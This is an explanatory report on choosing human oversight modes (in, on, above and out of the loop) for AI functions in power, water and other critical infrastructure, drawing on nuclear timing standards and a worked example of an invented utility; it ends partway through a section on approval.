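# Human Oversight of AI in Critical Infrastructure: In, On, Above and Out of the Loop

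## The four oversight modes and what each asks of a person

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would seriously harm public health, safety or the economy, such as power, water, transport and communications. European Union law counts eleven sectors, which *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) lists as energy, transport, banking, finance, health, drinking water, wastewater, digital infrastructure, public administration, space and food. Most of these sectors depend on operational technology, the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment such as valves, breakers and pumps. While a mistake in an office computer usually spoils a record, a mistake in operational technology can burst a water main or cut the power to a hospital.

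AI has different degrees of control over these systems. Some AI only gives advice. For example, a program monitors a pump's vibration and temperature and warns that a bearing will probably fail, and a maintenance planner decides whether to take the pump out of service. Other AI controls equipment directly, such as software that balances load on an electricity network within milliseconds by sending commands straight to devices. Inspection robots move by themselves but normally do not affect the supply of power or water. Drones photograph transmission towers, crawling robots go through pipes and tunnels, and underwater vehicles check cables, which keeps people out of dangerous places.

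An oversight mode is the role a person has in relation to an AI system's actions. There are four modes: in, on, above and out of the loop. A mode applies to a single function within a larger system, such as balancing load or restoring a tripped line, not to a whole power grid or hospital.

### One circuit breaker under each mode

A circuit breaker is a heavy switch that can cut the current to a power line. Leaving it closed can damage an overloaded line, but opening it may leave customers without power and pushes the current onto neighbouring lines, which can then overload too.

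Suppose the load on a power line keeps climbing on a hot afternoon, and the AI monitoring the line selects "open the breaker" as the right action. The oversight mode determines what happens next.

| Mode | Who starts the opening | Who can stop it | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | The AI proposes it; a person's approval sends the command | The person, by refusing | The breaker stays closed and the line goes on heating |
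| On the loop | The AI | The person watching, by cancelling the command or taking control | The breaker opens |
| Above the loop | The AI, under rules that people set and can revise | Nobody follows this opening; people can change or suspend the rules for later ones | The breaker opens, and so does every later one that fits the rules |
| Out of the loop | The AI, within fixed limits | No person; only the limits and any separate protective device | The breaker opens; no person had a part to play |

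In the loop means that the AI cannot act until a person approves. The operator has to judge each case, with enough information to disagree with the AI and enough time to consider that information. The constant risk is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice, or the absence of a warning, without enough checking.

In on-the-loop oversight, the AI acts by itself while a person watches and can interrupt, override or take control. The person has to stay attentive during long stretches when nothing needs doing. They also need situation awareness: knowing the state of the system, what it means and what is likely to happen next. An operator who notices the AI's command but has lost track of the neighbouring lines cannot tell whether to cancel it.

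People above the loop set goals, limits and escalation rules, and can change or suspend them, but do not follow each action. In the breaker example, engineers might have decided weeks earlier that the AI may open certain breakers above a certain load, may never cut off a hospital, and must call a person before disconnecting more than a given number of homes. Those rules define the operating envelope, the range of conditions and actions within which the AI may act. People in this role need foresight to write the rules and discipline to review them after seeing the results.

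In the out-of-the-loop mode, the AI carries out the function with no person taking part while it runs, normally within fixed limits and with a fallback. The fallback is a prepared way of running without the AI, either by hand or with simpler automation. The person on shift has nothing to do for this function until the fallback is needed. The demanding work is done beforehand by the people who choose and test the limits.

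Protective relays have long opened breakers without an operator. When a short circuit occurs on a high-voltage line, the relay opens the breaker in roughly a tenth of a second. The relay is ordinary automation, not AI. It is also a safety function, a separate device or program that brings equipment to a safe state whatever the main controller does.

The relay also shows how timing can rule out some oversight modes. The time margin is the time available before harm minus the time a person needs to notice, decide and act. An overloaded line may take minutes to reach a dangerous temperature, so an operator who needs one minute has some margin left. For a short circuit, the margin is negative. Requiring approval would leave the fault in place too long, and an operator with a cancel button could not press it in time.

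Of the four modes, above the loop and out of the loop are the hardest to tell apart, because in neither does anybody look at individual breaker openings. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a usable test. People are still involved in running a system if they can inspect what it has been doing and revise its limits for the setting it works in. A choice that nobody can revisit during the system's life was part of the design. The paper's example is a car's emergency braking, which acts too fast for a driver to correct. A person who can adjust its sensitivity, and does so based on experience, is still involved in running it. By that test, a utility that set its breaker rules three years ago and has assigned nobody to review them has people above the loop in name only.

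### Where the vocabulary comes from

The terms are older than AI in control rooms, and part of their history lies in research on undersea vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people and computers could share the remote control of vehicles fitted with sensors and mechanical arms. Human divers were close to their depth limits, and no robot could do varied work unaided, so the compromise was supervisory control. Under this arrangement, a machine with its own sensors, motors and computer acts by itself for short periods under restricted conditions, while a person monitors it from a distance and occasionally reprograms it or takes the controls. The person's role combined watching, setting rules and taking over, which later terms separate.

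The same research tradition produced the "levels of automation", a ten-step scale from a person doing everything to a computer acting without consulting anyone. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, meant it as an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. They also divided the work into four classes: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For the breaker, these are reading the line's temperature, predicting that it will overheat, picking the breaker to open and sending the command. A designer can fully automate the first three and leave the last to a person, who is then in the loop but depends on the machine for everything they know about the case. Parasuraman and colleagues warned that automation changes what people do as well as taking work away from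 them.

"In the loop" and "on the loop" became a contrasting pair in military writing, where the loop was the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting that a fighter goes through in combat. The US Air Force's *Air Force UAS Flight Plan* of 2009, a long-range plan for unmanned aircraft, predicted that people would increasingly be "on the loop", monitoring how machines carried out certain decisions while keeping the power to override them. The planners predicted this shift because they expected machines to complete the whole cycle in microseconds or less by 2047. They also described oversight from above the loop, though they didn't name it. They wanted commanders to adjust how much autonomy a system had by type and phase of mission, just as they set rules of engagement for their troops.

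Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which argued for a ban on autonomous weapons, sorted robotic weapons into human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-out-of-the-loop. It used "fully autonomous weapon" both for weapons with no human involvement and for those with a human on the loop whose supervision was too limited to make a difference. Human Rights Watch's *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013) pointed out that the US Department of Defense's directive used "autonomous weapon system" for both supervised and unsupervised weapons. A weapon under close and effective supervision was therefore autonomous under the directive but not fully autonomous under *Losing Humanity*.

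Civilian policy usually refers to the ethics guidelines that a high-level expert group wrote for the European Commission in 2019. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) endorsed the group's requirements and named three ways to achieve oversight: human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command, the last of which puts people in charge of what the AI does overall. The guidelines were not binding, but one of their principles matters for every mode: other things being equal, the less oversight a person can exercise, the more testing and the stricter governance a system needs.

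"Human-in-command" has no single settled meaning. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, define it as ultimate human authority over an AI system, but their example is case-by-case approval. A researcher reviews an AI's predictions of safety risks in a clinical trial, then approves, modifies or rejects its recommendations. Their example of a human in the loop is also case-by-case approval, with a researcher confirming an AI's choice of trial participants. A reader who finds "human-in-command" in a procurement document should check what the system does when the person does nothing, because the term doesn't specify this.

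Sharma and Pursiainen brought the terms to infrastructure. They kept the three European modes, added fully automated operation, and gave each a human role:

- Out of the loop, the human has no role in routine operation. The system runs within predefined safety constraints and has fallback mechanisms.
- The human on the loop is a supervisor, who can monitor, interrupt, override or reclaim control.
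- The human in the loop is a gatekeeper, without whose approval the system cannot proceed.
- The human in command is a policy-maker, who defines goals, safety limits, rules of engagement and the thresholds at which the AI must escalate.

Sharma and Pursiainen's "human-in-command" is the mode this report calls above the loop. *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, a training card for British defence projects, uses "over-the-loop" for a similar mode, in which a person has strategic oversight without detailed control. Sharma and Pursiainen also match modes to tasks and sectors, which is relevant to choosing between them. Their paper is conceptual and draws on earlier literature, standards and law. It defines the roles but contains no measurements of how well people perform in them.

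### Why approval and supervision differ in kind

Approval and supervision are next to each other on the ten-step ladder. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto the suggestion before it goes ahead. Baum and Laux argue that this is a change in kind rather than another small increase in the machine's authority. The approver helps produce the action, whereas the supervisor stands outside a process that would run anyway and can correct it.

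In-the-loop and on-the-loop oversight can be distinguished by the person's causal role. A person is in the loop if no run of the process can produce its output without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if every default run produces an output without their help, but they could step in and prevent, modify or override it. A default run is one in which nobody outside the process intervenes.

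The definitions settle some cases that people otherwise argue about. Suppose an operator watches the countdown to a breaker opening and deliberately lets it run out. If the system needed the operator's sign-off, the operator was a gate, even if the click was routine. If it didn't, watching did not affect that opening, but it was still useful because the operator could have stopped a faulty command. An engineer who reviews the AI's switching commands in batches can stop any of them if the review happens before they take effect. If the breaker opened on Friday and the review is on Monday, the engineer can only change what the system does next time.

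Baum and Laux use "on the loop" more broadly than Sharma and Pursiainen do. They include live supervision, later review of logs, and limits set in advance, so they treat a person above the loop as a special case of a person on it. But they concede that setting limits is a different kind of control, because it governs the range of decisions a system may make rather than any single decision. Keeping "on" and "above" separate is useful when staffing a control room, because watching a screen and writing rules require different people, at different hours, with different training.

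The break between approval and supervision may matter less than Baum and Laux suggest. If one operator approves every proposal within two seconds, and another has two seconds to veto each one but never does, the same breakers open on both shifts. Baum and Laux accept this. Their categories describe the structure of an arrangement but don't guarantee its quality, and a supervisor who really monitors may protect people better than an approver who clicks through.

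This structural difference matters most when the operator can't intervene. If the operator has left the room, the screen has frozen, or the link to the substation has dropped, a system that needs approval stops acting, while a supervised system carries on. Neither default is safe, because failing to open a breaker can lead to the loss of a line and opening one wrongly can start a blackout. Choosing between the two modes therefore partly means choosing which of these errors the system risks making when human oversight fails. The ladder of levels obscures that choice, which seems the best reason to accept Baum and Laux's distinction, although it rests on conceptual argument rather than data.

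They also argue, less convincingly, that oversight is by definition external, so an approver as such is not an overseer. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, similarly say that a gate people pass as a matter of routine supplies no oversight. That is surely right about routine clicking, but it does not follow that an approver with the time, information and authority to refuse supplies none. Sharma and Pursiainen, like most writers on the subject, count approval as a mode of oversight. The stricter view is still useful as a practical warning that someone who must act for the process to run is part of that process and will find it hard to keep a critical distance from it. Where the same operator has to approve actions and also watch over the system, Baum and Laux recommend that someone independent, at another level of the organisation, review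 the overall pattern of decisions.

### Where the terms mislead

"Out of the loop" can refer to a design choice or a human performance problem. As an oversight mode, it means that somebody decided a function should run without a person. The out-of-the-loop performance problem is the loss of awareness and skill that makes people slow or wrong when automation hands control back to them. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) uses the phrase in this second sense, and describes intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep operators involved and reduce the problem. An operator can be on the loop by design, sitting at the right screen with a working override, and still lack the awareness or skill to take over when the alarm sounds. A protective relay runs without a person but doesn't create this problem, because nobody has to take over from it.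 But if the fallback for an unattended function is manual control, the problem returns, because the people who have to take over never take part in running it.

A single system can also use more than one mode. Sharma and Pursiainen treat the modes as complementary, and expect infrastructure to run several at once or switch between them. In Baum and Laux's example, a car needs the driver to confirm lane changes, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency before the driver can react. Similarly, a grid operator might approve the AI's plan for restoring a tripped line and supervise its voltage adjustments while load balancing runs unattended. Switching is risky because the operator may mistake which mode is active. An operator who thinks the system is waiting for approval, when it will actually act unless vetoed in time, could still be deciding when the breaker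 opens.

Even for one function, whether a human is in the loop can depend on where the loop is drawn. The British training card gives the example of an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. The pilot identifies a hostile aircraft and decides to fire. The missile then flies to a set region, searches with its own radar and works out the interception. A human is in the loop if the loop is the decision to launch, but not if it is the guidance to the target. Similarly, an operator may arm an automatic switching scheme before a storm, but no person takes part in any of the openings that follow. Saying that a power grid "has a human in the loop" is therefore of little use without specifying which function, and which step of it, is meant.

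Finally, a function can run without a person while people still operate the infrastructure as a whole. Sharma and Pursiainen blur this distinction by labelling their out-of-the-loop mode "Fully AI-Automated", although they apply it to jobs such as millisecond load balancing inside systems that people still run. The term "fully autonomous operation" is better reserved for AI control of a whole system, or of a high-consequence function, with nobody approving, supervising or able to take back control in time. People can disagree about which functions have high consequences, so some cases will be borderline, but the main distinction is clear. A grid whose balancing software runs unattended is not fully autonomous while control room staff can disconnect the software and carry on by simpler means. It would become fully autonomous if the staff left, or if they could not disconnect the software in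 time to prevent damage.

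## Choosing a mode for each function

A utility that introduces AI has to choose an oversight mode for each function, and it may have to defend each choice years later. A fixed procedure makes the choices easier to compare and check. The six steps below combine selection criteria from Sharma and Pursiainen with timing methods from nuclear power, where engineers have spent decades deciding which actions they can leave to an operator.

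1. List the functions that the AI will carry out.
2. Find the time margin for each function.
3. Rate the worst consequence of a mistake, and ask whether anyone could undo it.
4. Ask how familiar the situation is to the AI.
5. Ask what the person would know that the AI does not.
6. Assign a mode, together with a trigger for changing it.

The question about time margin comes early because it can rule out a mode. The later questions mostly help choose among the remaining modes.

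A useful list of functions is often longer than people expect. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed eighteen senior practitioners about AI in software engineering. One, a consultant on underwater vehicles, had a customer who wanted to run a vehicle autonomously at the press of one button. The consultant thought engineers would have to break the project into 250 testable parts.

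A function is small enough to have a single mode when it has one deadline and one worst consequence. Software that restores a tripped power line, for example, may plan the switching sequence and close the breaker. A bad plan does no harm until somebody carries it out, whereas closing the breaker at the wrong moment can electrocute a repair crew. Planning and closing are therefore separate functions and may need different modes.

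### Finding the time margin

The time available before harm, the first part of the time margin, is usually shorter than it looks because equipment takes time to respond to a command. In *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues call the deadline minus this response time the "last time to decide". For instance, an overloaded line heats up and expands until protective equipment disconnects it. To prevent that, an operator has to start early enough for the remedy to work before the disconnection.

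Grid frequency shows how small the available time can be. In a 50 Hz grid, the generators spin in step, at a speed that produces 50 cycles of alternating current per second. If a large power station suddenly fails, the remaining machines supply the missing power out of their own kinetic energy, so they slow down and the frequency falls. The initial rate of the fall is:

Fall in frequency (Hz per second) = f0 × ΔP / (2 × E)

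Here f0 is the normal frequency, ΔP is the lost power and E is the kinetic energy stored in the spinning machines. The 2 is there because kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed, so a machine that loses 1% of its energy slows by about 0.5%.

Suppose a 50 Hz grid with 150 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy loses 1.8 gigawatts of generation. The frequency starts to fall at 50 × 1.8 / (2 × 150), or 0.3 Hz per second. After four seconds it reaches 48.8 Hz, the level at which Britain's grid starts disconnecting customers automatically to save the rest of the system. The calculation assumes that nothing responds in the meantime, because the aim is to find how long a response can take.

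If the response comes from a battery that needs one second to reach full power, the decision must come within three seconds of the failure. An operator who needs 30 seconds to notice the fall, decide and press a button would have a time margin of minus 27 seconds. Better training or a better screen cannot close that gap. The grid would need fifteen times as much stored energy for the same loss to take a minute to reach 48.8 Hz. Stored energy is falling on many grids, since solar panels and batteries contribute no spinning mass. With half the stored energy, the frequency would reach 48.8 Hz in two seconds, so a utility should repeat the calculation whenever its mix of generators changes.

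A negative margin rules out both human approval and live supervision of the individual action, but that alone is not a reason to use AI. A simple controller that releases battery power when the frequency drops may work as well as AI, and engineers can test it more thoroughly.

Operators have minutes to restore a line. Suppose a line has tripped and a neighbouring line, which now carries the extra current, will reach its temperature limit in 20 minutes. If switching takes two minutes and an operator needs eight to check and approve the AI's plan, there are ten minutes to spare.

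Maintenance planning gives people days to decide. If a pump bearing will probably fail in ten days, and getting and fitting the part takes four, the planner has six days to make a decision that takes half a day.

Many control-room decisions allow minutes or hours for a response. Mussi and colleagues report that railway controllers have minutes to respond to an accident or technical failure, and from minutes to a few hours to reroute trains around a temporary obstruction. Air traffic supervisors can plan some changes to the division of airspace one or two hours ahead, but have to make others within minutes, such as when a controller falls ill. A person can probably act in time in these cases, but it is difficult to decide how much time is enough.

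### How nuclear regulators decide whether people have enough time

Little evidence exists on how long people need when an AI hands them a decision. The best-developed methods for estimating this time come from nuclear power stations and concern conventional automation, not AI.

The American Nuclear Society's standard on operator response times is ANSI/ANS-58.8. According to the conference paper *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*, the 1984 edition gave designers simple timing requirements for deciding whether an operator could start a safety system or whether it had to start automatically. The next edition, *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994), set out how to determine the minimum time that a design must allow for an operator to act. The criteria deliberately allowed more time than operators were expected to need to act correctly.

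In 1995 an advisory committee of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) recommended that the NRC not rely on the standard to settle a long-running question about operator timing, because the standard's technical basis was not available for review. The current edition, ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers how to calculate, validate and track the time each manual action requires.

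Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects safety systems to start automatically in any fault that needs a response within about 30 minutes, and expects a reactor to stay safe for that long without human help. Its guidance, *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), states that the 30 minutes did not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need. The reasoning is that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an event begins, when they face many alarms and do not yet understand the situation. The rule makes designers build automatic systems large enough to cover the first 30 minutes.

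During the 30 minutes, operators may still start a safety system early or repair one that has failed, but the design should prevent them from switching off one that is responding correctly.

This example illustrates ONR's method with invented numbers. An alarm signals that a plant needs extra cooling, and the pumps must start within 50 minutes. Analysts estimate that the operators will need 12 minutes to detect the problem, diagnose it and plan a response. However, the analysts may not count on any operator action before minute 30, so if starting the pumps takes eight minutes, they assume the pumps will be running by minute 38, 12 minutes before the deadline. If detection, diagnosis and planning took 35 minutes, the action would start at minute 35 and finish at minute 43. If the pumps had to start within 25 minutes, designers would have to automate them.

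Regulators differ on when to start counting the time available for operators to act. ONR starts when the plant alerts the operator, while the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association starts at the event itself. The difference matters for AI because a system that compensates for a growing fault can use up much of the available time before anyone hears an alarm. The International Atomic Energy Agency's guidance gives the examples of 30 minutes for control-room actions and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere in the plant, where someone may have to walk to a valve.

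A grid or water company should not copy the 30-minute figure. ONR accepts that it may have limited value at simpler facilities, and gives the example of a crane driver. The driver is already controlling the load, the possible faults are few and obvious, and the right response is always to stop, so an analyst can assume a much faster reaction. Approving one kind of switching plan all day is somewhat like the crane driver's job, while taking over a whole network after the AI has failed is more like the reactor crew's.

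The NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (NUREG-1852, 2007) covers actions that staff take outside the control room during a fire. It compares the time available for each action with the time required. The time available runs from the first cue to the harm. The time required includes diagnosis, fetching equipment, travelling, doing the work and checking the result. An action is feasible if it fits within the available time. To be reliable, it must fit repeatedly, with different crews and under varying conditions. A crew that succeeds once in three attempts has shown only that the action is feasible.

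NUREG-1852 also cites NUREG-0711, the NRC's general guide to reviewing human-factors engineering. Under NUREG-0711, reviewers look for tests showing that staff can finish their tasks in time while keeping good situation awareness and an acceptable workload. An operator who approves every action on time but has lost track of the network would fail such a test.

In 2004, while working on a later-abandoned rule about manual actions during fires, the NRC asked six experts how much longer an action would take in a real fire than in a drill. Their work is in an appendix to NUREG-1852. In one scenario, two workers in different rooms had to protect a cooling system while a supervisor coordinated them by radio. The drill time was 24 minutes. To allow for problems such as smoke, stiff valves and differences between crews, the experts mostly added between 25% and 100%, with an average of about 50%.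 In a harder version, three valves had already closed by themselves. The drill time was 32 minutes, and the experts estimated that the work would take between 43 and 60 minutes in a real fire.

The panel concluded that the available time should be at least double the drill time. The NRC published this as an illustration, not a requirement, and it rests on expert judgement about fires. It is still a reasonable starting point for a utility with no data of its own. In the line restoration example, doubling the operator's eight minutes to sixteen cuts the time margin from ten minutes to two.

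In 1996 the owner of the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey changed the procedure for switching its emergency cooling from a storage tank to recirculated water. The switch included more than ten manual actions, and the new design assumed that operators had 11.3 minutes to complete it after a small leak. NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) reports that inspectors found the owner lacked adequate evidence that crews could manage in the worst case, when a particular valve failed to close automatically. The plant's simulator could not reproduce that failure, so no crew had practised it, and the analysis left out credible operator errors. A utility would make the same mistake if it timed its operators only while the AI was working properly.

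### Consequences, familiarity and the person's own knowledge

A positive time margin means that a person could take part in a decision. Whether they should depends partly on the worst harm a mistake could cause. An operator can usually reclose a breaker that opened wrongly, but nobody can recall contaminated water once people have drunk it. The rating of this harm has to cover failing to act as well as acting wrongly, because a system that waits for approval will sometimes wait too long.

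A separate safety function can limit the damage from an AI's mistakes, which may justify giving the AI more freedom. Mussi and colleagues give the example of railways, where signalling works independently of the software that reschedules trains. A poor rescheduling decision can cause long delays, but the signals still keep trains apart. Without independent signalling, the same software would need much closer oversight.

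Human approval is not a safety function, because people make mistakes too. The NRC's notice quotes a rule from ANSI/ANS-58.8 that lets designers leave a safety-related action to an operator only if one error in one manipulation cannot push the plant beyond its design limits. By analogy, if one careless click on "approve" could poison a town's water, the utility needs a device that blocks a harmful dose regardless of who approved it.

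Comparing error rates directly can mislead. NRC's *Item B-17*, an assessment from 1982, assumed that trained operators would fail once in 100 attempts in the stressful period just after an accident began and once in 1,000 attempts later on, while automatic controls would fail once in 10,000. All three figures were assumptions, and the last one referred to purpose-built safety controls, so it would be wrong to apply it to an AI that selects actions from learned patterns.

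Familiarity matters because AI works best in conditions similar to those in its training data. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that in new conditions a system may fail to act, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. A function can be familiar on most days but not on the few when a mistake would do the most damage. A utility can list the conditions in the training and test data and look for gaps. The data may include hundreds of summer peaks but no ice storm, or may predate the connection of a large data centre to the network.

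The last question before choosing a mode is what the person would know that the AI does not. In the scheme that Mussi and colleagues describe, railway controllers can judge the AI's proposals against priorities and local information that the software lacks. A grid operator may know from a phone call that a repair crew is still working on a line. But if the operator sees only the AI's own summary, requiring their approval adds delay and hardly any new judgement.

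The utility can fix that by giving the operator an independent source of information, such as a separate sensor reading or direct contact with the crew. Or it can put the missing knowledge into the system's rules, for example by having crews lock a line electronically while they work on it. The lock is often better because it still works when the operator is busy.

### Assigning the mode and its trigger

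With these answers, most functions fall into place:

- If the time margin is negative, the function has to run out of the loop or above the loop, depending on whether anyone will review its limits during operation.
- If there is time, a wrong action would do lasting harm and waiting is fairly safe, a person should approve each action.
- If waiting is more dangerous than most wrong actions, and people can reverse those actions, supervision on the loop is the better choice.
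- If the actions are frequent, familiar and easy to reverse, people can work above the loop and spend their time on the limits.

Some functions fit none of these descriptions, such as one where the margin is negative, an error would do permanent harm, and the AI has little experience of the conditions. It would be a mistake to give the AI such a function because people are too slow. The utility can instead use simpler automation, add a safety function, or change the equipment to gain time. For instance, a bigger storage tank can give operators hours rather than minutes to decide.

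Bosch and colleagues concluded from their interviews that an organisation should match an AI's authority to its own ability to oversee and check the system, so more autonomy is not progress in itself. They offer this as a hypothesis for later studies to test. Their evidence comes from software development, but there is no obvious reason the idea would apply less to a pumping station.

Each mode also needs a trigger, a measurable condition for switching to another mode. For example, the AI might need approval for every switching action if two or more transmission lines are out of service. Software can detect that condition, and an inspector can check it. "If the situation becomes abnormal" is too vague, because the people on shift will disagree about when it applies.

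The trigger has to leave the operator enough time to take over. ONR expects analysts to allow time for the operator to finish the current task, understand the situation and deal with a burst of alarms. If the AI hands over only when it has run out of options, most of the available time is gone before the operator starts. For example, a storm warning six hours ahead is a better trigger than the first fallen power line.

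An AI's own uncertainty can also serve as a trigger. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes a proposed grid assistant that alerts operators in advance when it has low confidence in its actions. Because a system can be confidently wrong in unfamiliar conditions, this trigger should be combined with one that does not depend on the AI's judgement, such as the number of lines out of service.

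The utility should repeat the steps when the system changes. The NRC's staff carry out a human-factors review if a modification alters people's roles, tasks or timing and could affect safety. A software update that makes an AI act in two seconds instead of two minutes would meet that description, even if the operator's screen looked the same.

### Matching modes to tasks and sectors

As a shortcut, Sharma and Pursiainen assign a mode to each type of task. They place routine operation and instantaneous stabilisation, such as balancing load within milliseconds, out of the loop. Predictive maintenance and steady-state operation go on the loop, and restoring or reconfiguring a service goes in the loop. They assign crisis management and disaster recovery to people above the loop because these require political, legal and ethical accountability.

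They also match modes to sectors, using examples of robots and other AI with a physical body:

| Sector | Examples | Recommended modes |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Drones and robots that inspect towers, pipelines and wind farms | On or in the loop; above the loop in large outages |
| Transport | Autonomous vehicles, drones and ships | On the loop in routine running; in or above the loop in emergencies |
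| Water, wastewater and digital infrastructure | Robots that inspect pipes, dams and undersea cables | On the loop for inspection; in the loop where a decision affects safety or service |
| Health | Delivery robots, monitoring systems and robot-assisted surgery | In the loop by default; above the loop for strategic or ethically sensitive decisions |
| Food | Robots that plant, weed, spray and harvest | On the loop in routine work; in the loop where failure may affect safety, the environment or supply |
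| Space and other harsh environments | Orbital, planetary and subsea robots | Out of or on the loop in routine work; above the loop for decisions about the whole mission |

The matching is a reasonable first guess, but it is untested. For example, Sharma and Pursiainen did not compare how often restorations go wrong with and without approval.

The sector table is also easy to misread. The energy row covers inspection robots, so it is little help to someone buying software that opens breakers. The health row makes approval the default for both surgery and delivery robots, although they differ in consequence and timing. Approval makes sense before an incision, but a robot delivering clean sheets would be useless if it needed approval for every turn.

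The right mode can vary within a task category. Sharma and Pursiainen put predictive maintenance on the loop, which suits an AI that only collects readings and updates forecasts. But if the AI can also take a pump out of service, and the decision can wait for days, asking a planner to approve it has almost no downside.

Sharma and Pursiainen are weakest on crises. They assign crises to people above the loop, but place fast action to prevent cascading failures out of the loop. A sudden loss of generation can belong to both categories, because it can start a large blackout and calls for fast action. Calling it a crisis therefore doesn't determine which mode to use. The frequency calculation shows that no commander can do anything in the first four seconds, but over the next four hours commanders may have to decide which districts get power back first.

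Sharma and Pursiainen want people in charge of crises because AI performs badly in situations it has not encountered before. People above the loop can set limits in advance, so human command can cover even the first four seconds. But if they leave the AI running in a crisis, it still makes the individual decisions in those unfamiliar situations. Approval or manual operation addresses this concern better when there is time for it. Otherwise, protection has to come from limits and safety functions that engineers tested beforehand.

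People are not reliably better than automatic systems in a crisis. Sharma and Pursiainen acknowledge that stress, information overload and bias degrade human decisions. Dividing a crisis by time is therefore more useful than assigning all of it to one mode. Automatic systems can respond in the first seconds and people can manage the hours that follow, using priorities ranked in writing before the crisis.

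### The framework for grids, railways and air traffic

Two overlapping groups from one European research project, Mussi and colleagues and Leyli-abadi and colleagues, start from the decision instead of the sector. They worked with companies that run electricity grids in France and the Netherlands, railways in Germany and Switzerland, and air traffic control in Portugal. They found that decisions in all three industries share features such as tight deadlines, uncertain forecasts, conflicting goals and the need for several organisations to coordinate.

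Leyli-abadi and colleagues distinguish three ways for people and AI to work together. Under "AI-assisted full human control", the AI gathers information and may suggest options, but a person carries out the action. This is a strict form of in-the-loop oversight. Under "joint human-AI decision-making", either can observe, decide and act, so each needs information about what the other is doing. The oversight mode then depends on whether the AI has to wait for a person before acting. Under "full AI-based control", the AI performs simple functions by itself while a person coordinates them, which is close to above-the-loop oversight. If something fails, the system has to fall back to lower levels of automation, where people can intervene in detail.

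Unlike Sharma and Pursiainen, they do not assign tasks to these arrangements. They say that no single division of work suits every case and that designers have to reconsider it for each application and situation. This approach is less convenient than a table but probably more accurate. It leaves the hardest part, deciding how to divide the work, to readers, who therefore still need the time margin and the other questions.

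Their main example is GridOptions, one of the first AI decision-support tools in a transmission control room. It looks up to 24 hours ahead for overloaded lines and gives operators several plans for relieving them, with the pros and cons of each. The operator chooses a plan and carries it out. Offering several plans, instead of one recommendation to accept or reject, should make it harder for operators to approve a plan without thinking. Leyli-abadi and colleagues would allow more autonomy only after the tool has shown that it is reliable, robust and explainable. On this view, the right mode depends partly on the system's track record, so a utility can require operator approval at first and relax that requirement later.

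The two approaches differ most on supervision. Sharma and Pursiainen describe the person on the loop as a passive supervisor and recommend that role for steady-state operation. Mussi and colleagues cite human-factors research showing that passive supervisors quickly become less vigilant, grow tired and lose skills they do not use. They would instead make the person a "director" who gives instructions to one or more AI systems. Supervisors have the least to do during steady-state operation, so the objection applies directly to Sharma and Pursiainen's recommendation. However, the research is mostly about older automation, and the director role still needs testing in control rooms.

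Someone should therefore review the whole list of modes before approving it, because choices that are sensible individually may together leave one operator with eight hours of watching and a few seconds of emergency action. Mussi and colleagues argue that the tasks left to a person should add up to a meaningful job. If they don't, the utility can move some functions from supervision to approval to keep the operator involved, or remove the operator from other functions entirely.

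### Six functions at an invented utility

The table below applies the procedure to an invented company that supplies a city with electricity and water. The time available excludes the equipment's lead time. The time needed is double what crews took in drills, as the NRC panel suggested.

Two rows need explanation. The margin for closing a breaker is only two minutes, but approval is still the right mode because closing it too early could kill someone. If the operator runs out of time, protective equipment disconnects the neighbouring line. This may black out some customers, but their power can be restored. The right mode for power cuts in a shortage depends on the time available. A manager approves each round of cuts when forecasts give enough warning, while a sudden fall in frequency starts automatic cuts in an order that people agreed beforehand.

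| Function | Time margin (available − needed) | Worst consequence, and whether anyone can undo it | Mode | Trigger for changing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing battery power when frequency falls | 3 s − 60 s = −57 s | Regional blackout; people can restore power over several hours | Out of the loop, within fixed power limits | If frequency sensors disagree, a simple controller takes over |
| Choosing which districts lose power in a forecast shortage | 110 min − 40 min = 70 min | Death of someone who depends on medical equipment at home; permanent | In the loop | If frequency falls too fast for approval, automatic cuts follow the agreed order |
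| Closing a breaker to restore a tripped line | 18 min − 16 min = 2 min | Electrocution of a repair worker; permanent | In the loop | If nobody can confirm where the repair crew is, operators switch by hand |
| Adjusting chlorine in drinking water | 110 min − 30 min = 80 min | Illness across the city; permanent for some people | On the loop, with a separate device that blocks dangerous doses | If the AI proposes a dose outside the normal range, an operator must approve it |
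| Filling storage tanks when electricity is cheap | 10 h − 1 h = 9 h | Low water pressure; operators can correct it within hours | Above the loop, with a weekly review of the limits | If a tank falls below 40%, an operator supervises the pumps directly |
| Scheduling pump repairs | 6 days − 1 day = 5 days | Pump failure; costly, but engineers can replace the pump | In the loop | If failure looks likely within a day, the duty engineer decides at once |

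## Requiring a person to approve each action

The invented utility requires approval for three of its six functions: choosing which districts lose power in a forecast shortage, closing a breaker to restore a line, and scheduling pump repairs. The value of requiring approval depends on how often the approver rejects wrong proposals and how often they mistakenly reject right ones.

### One approval, step by step

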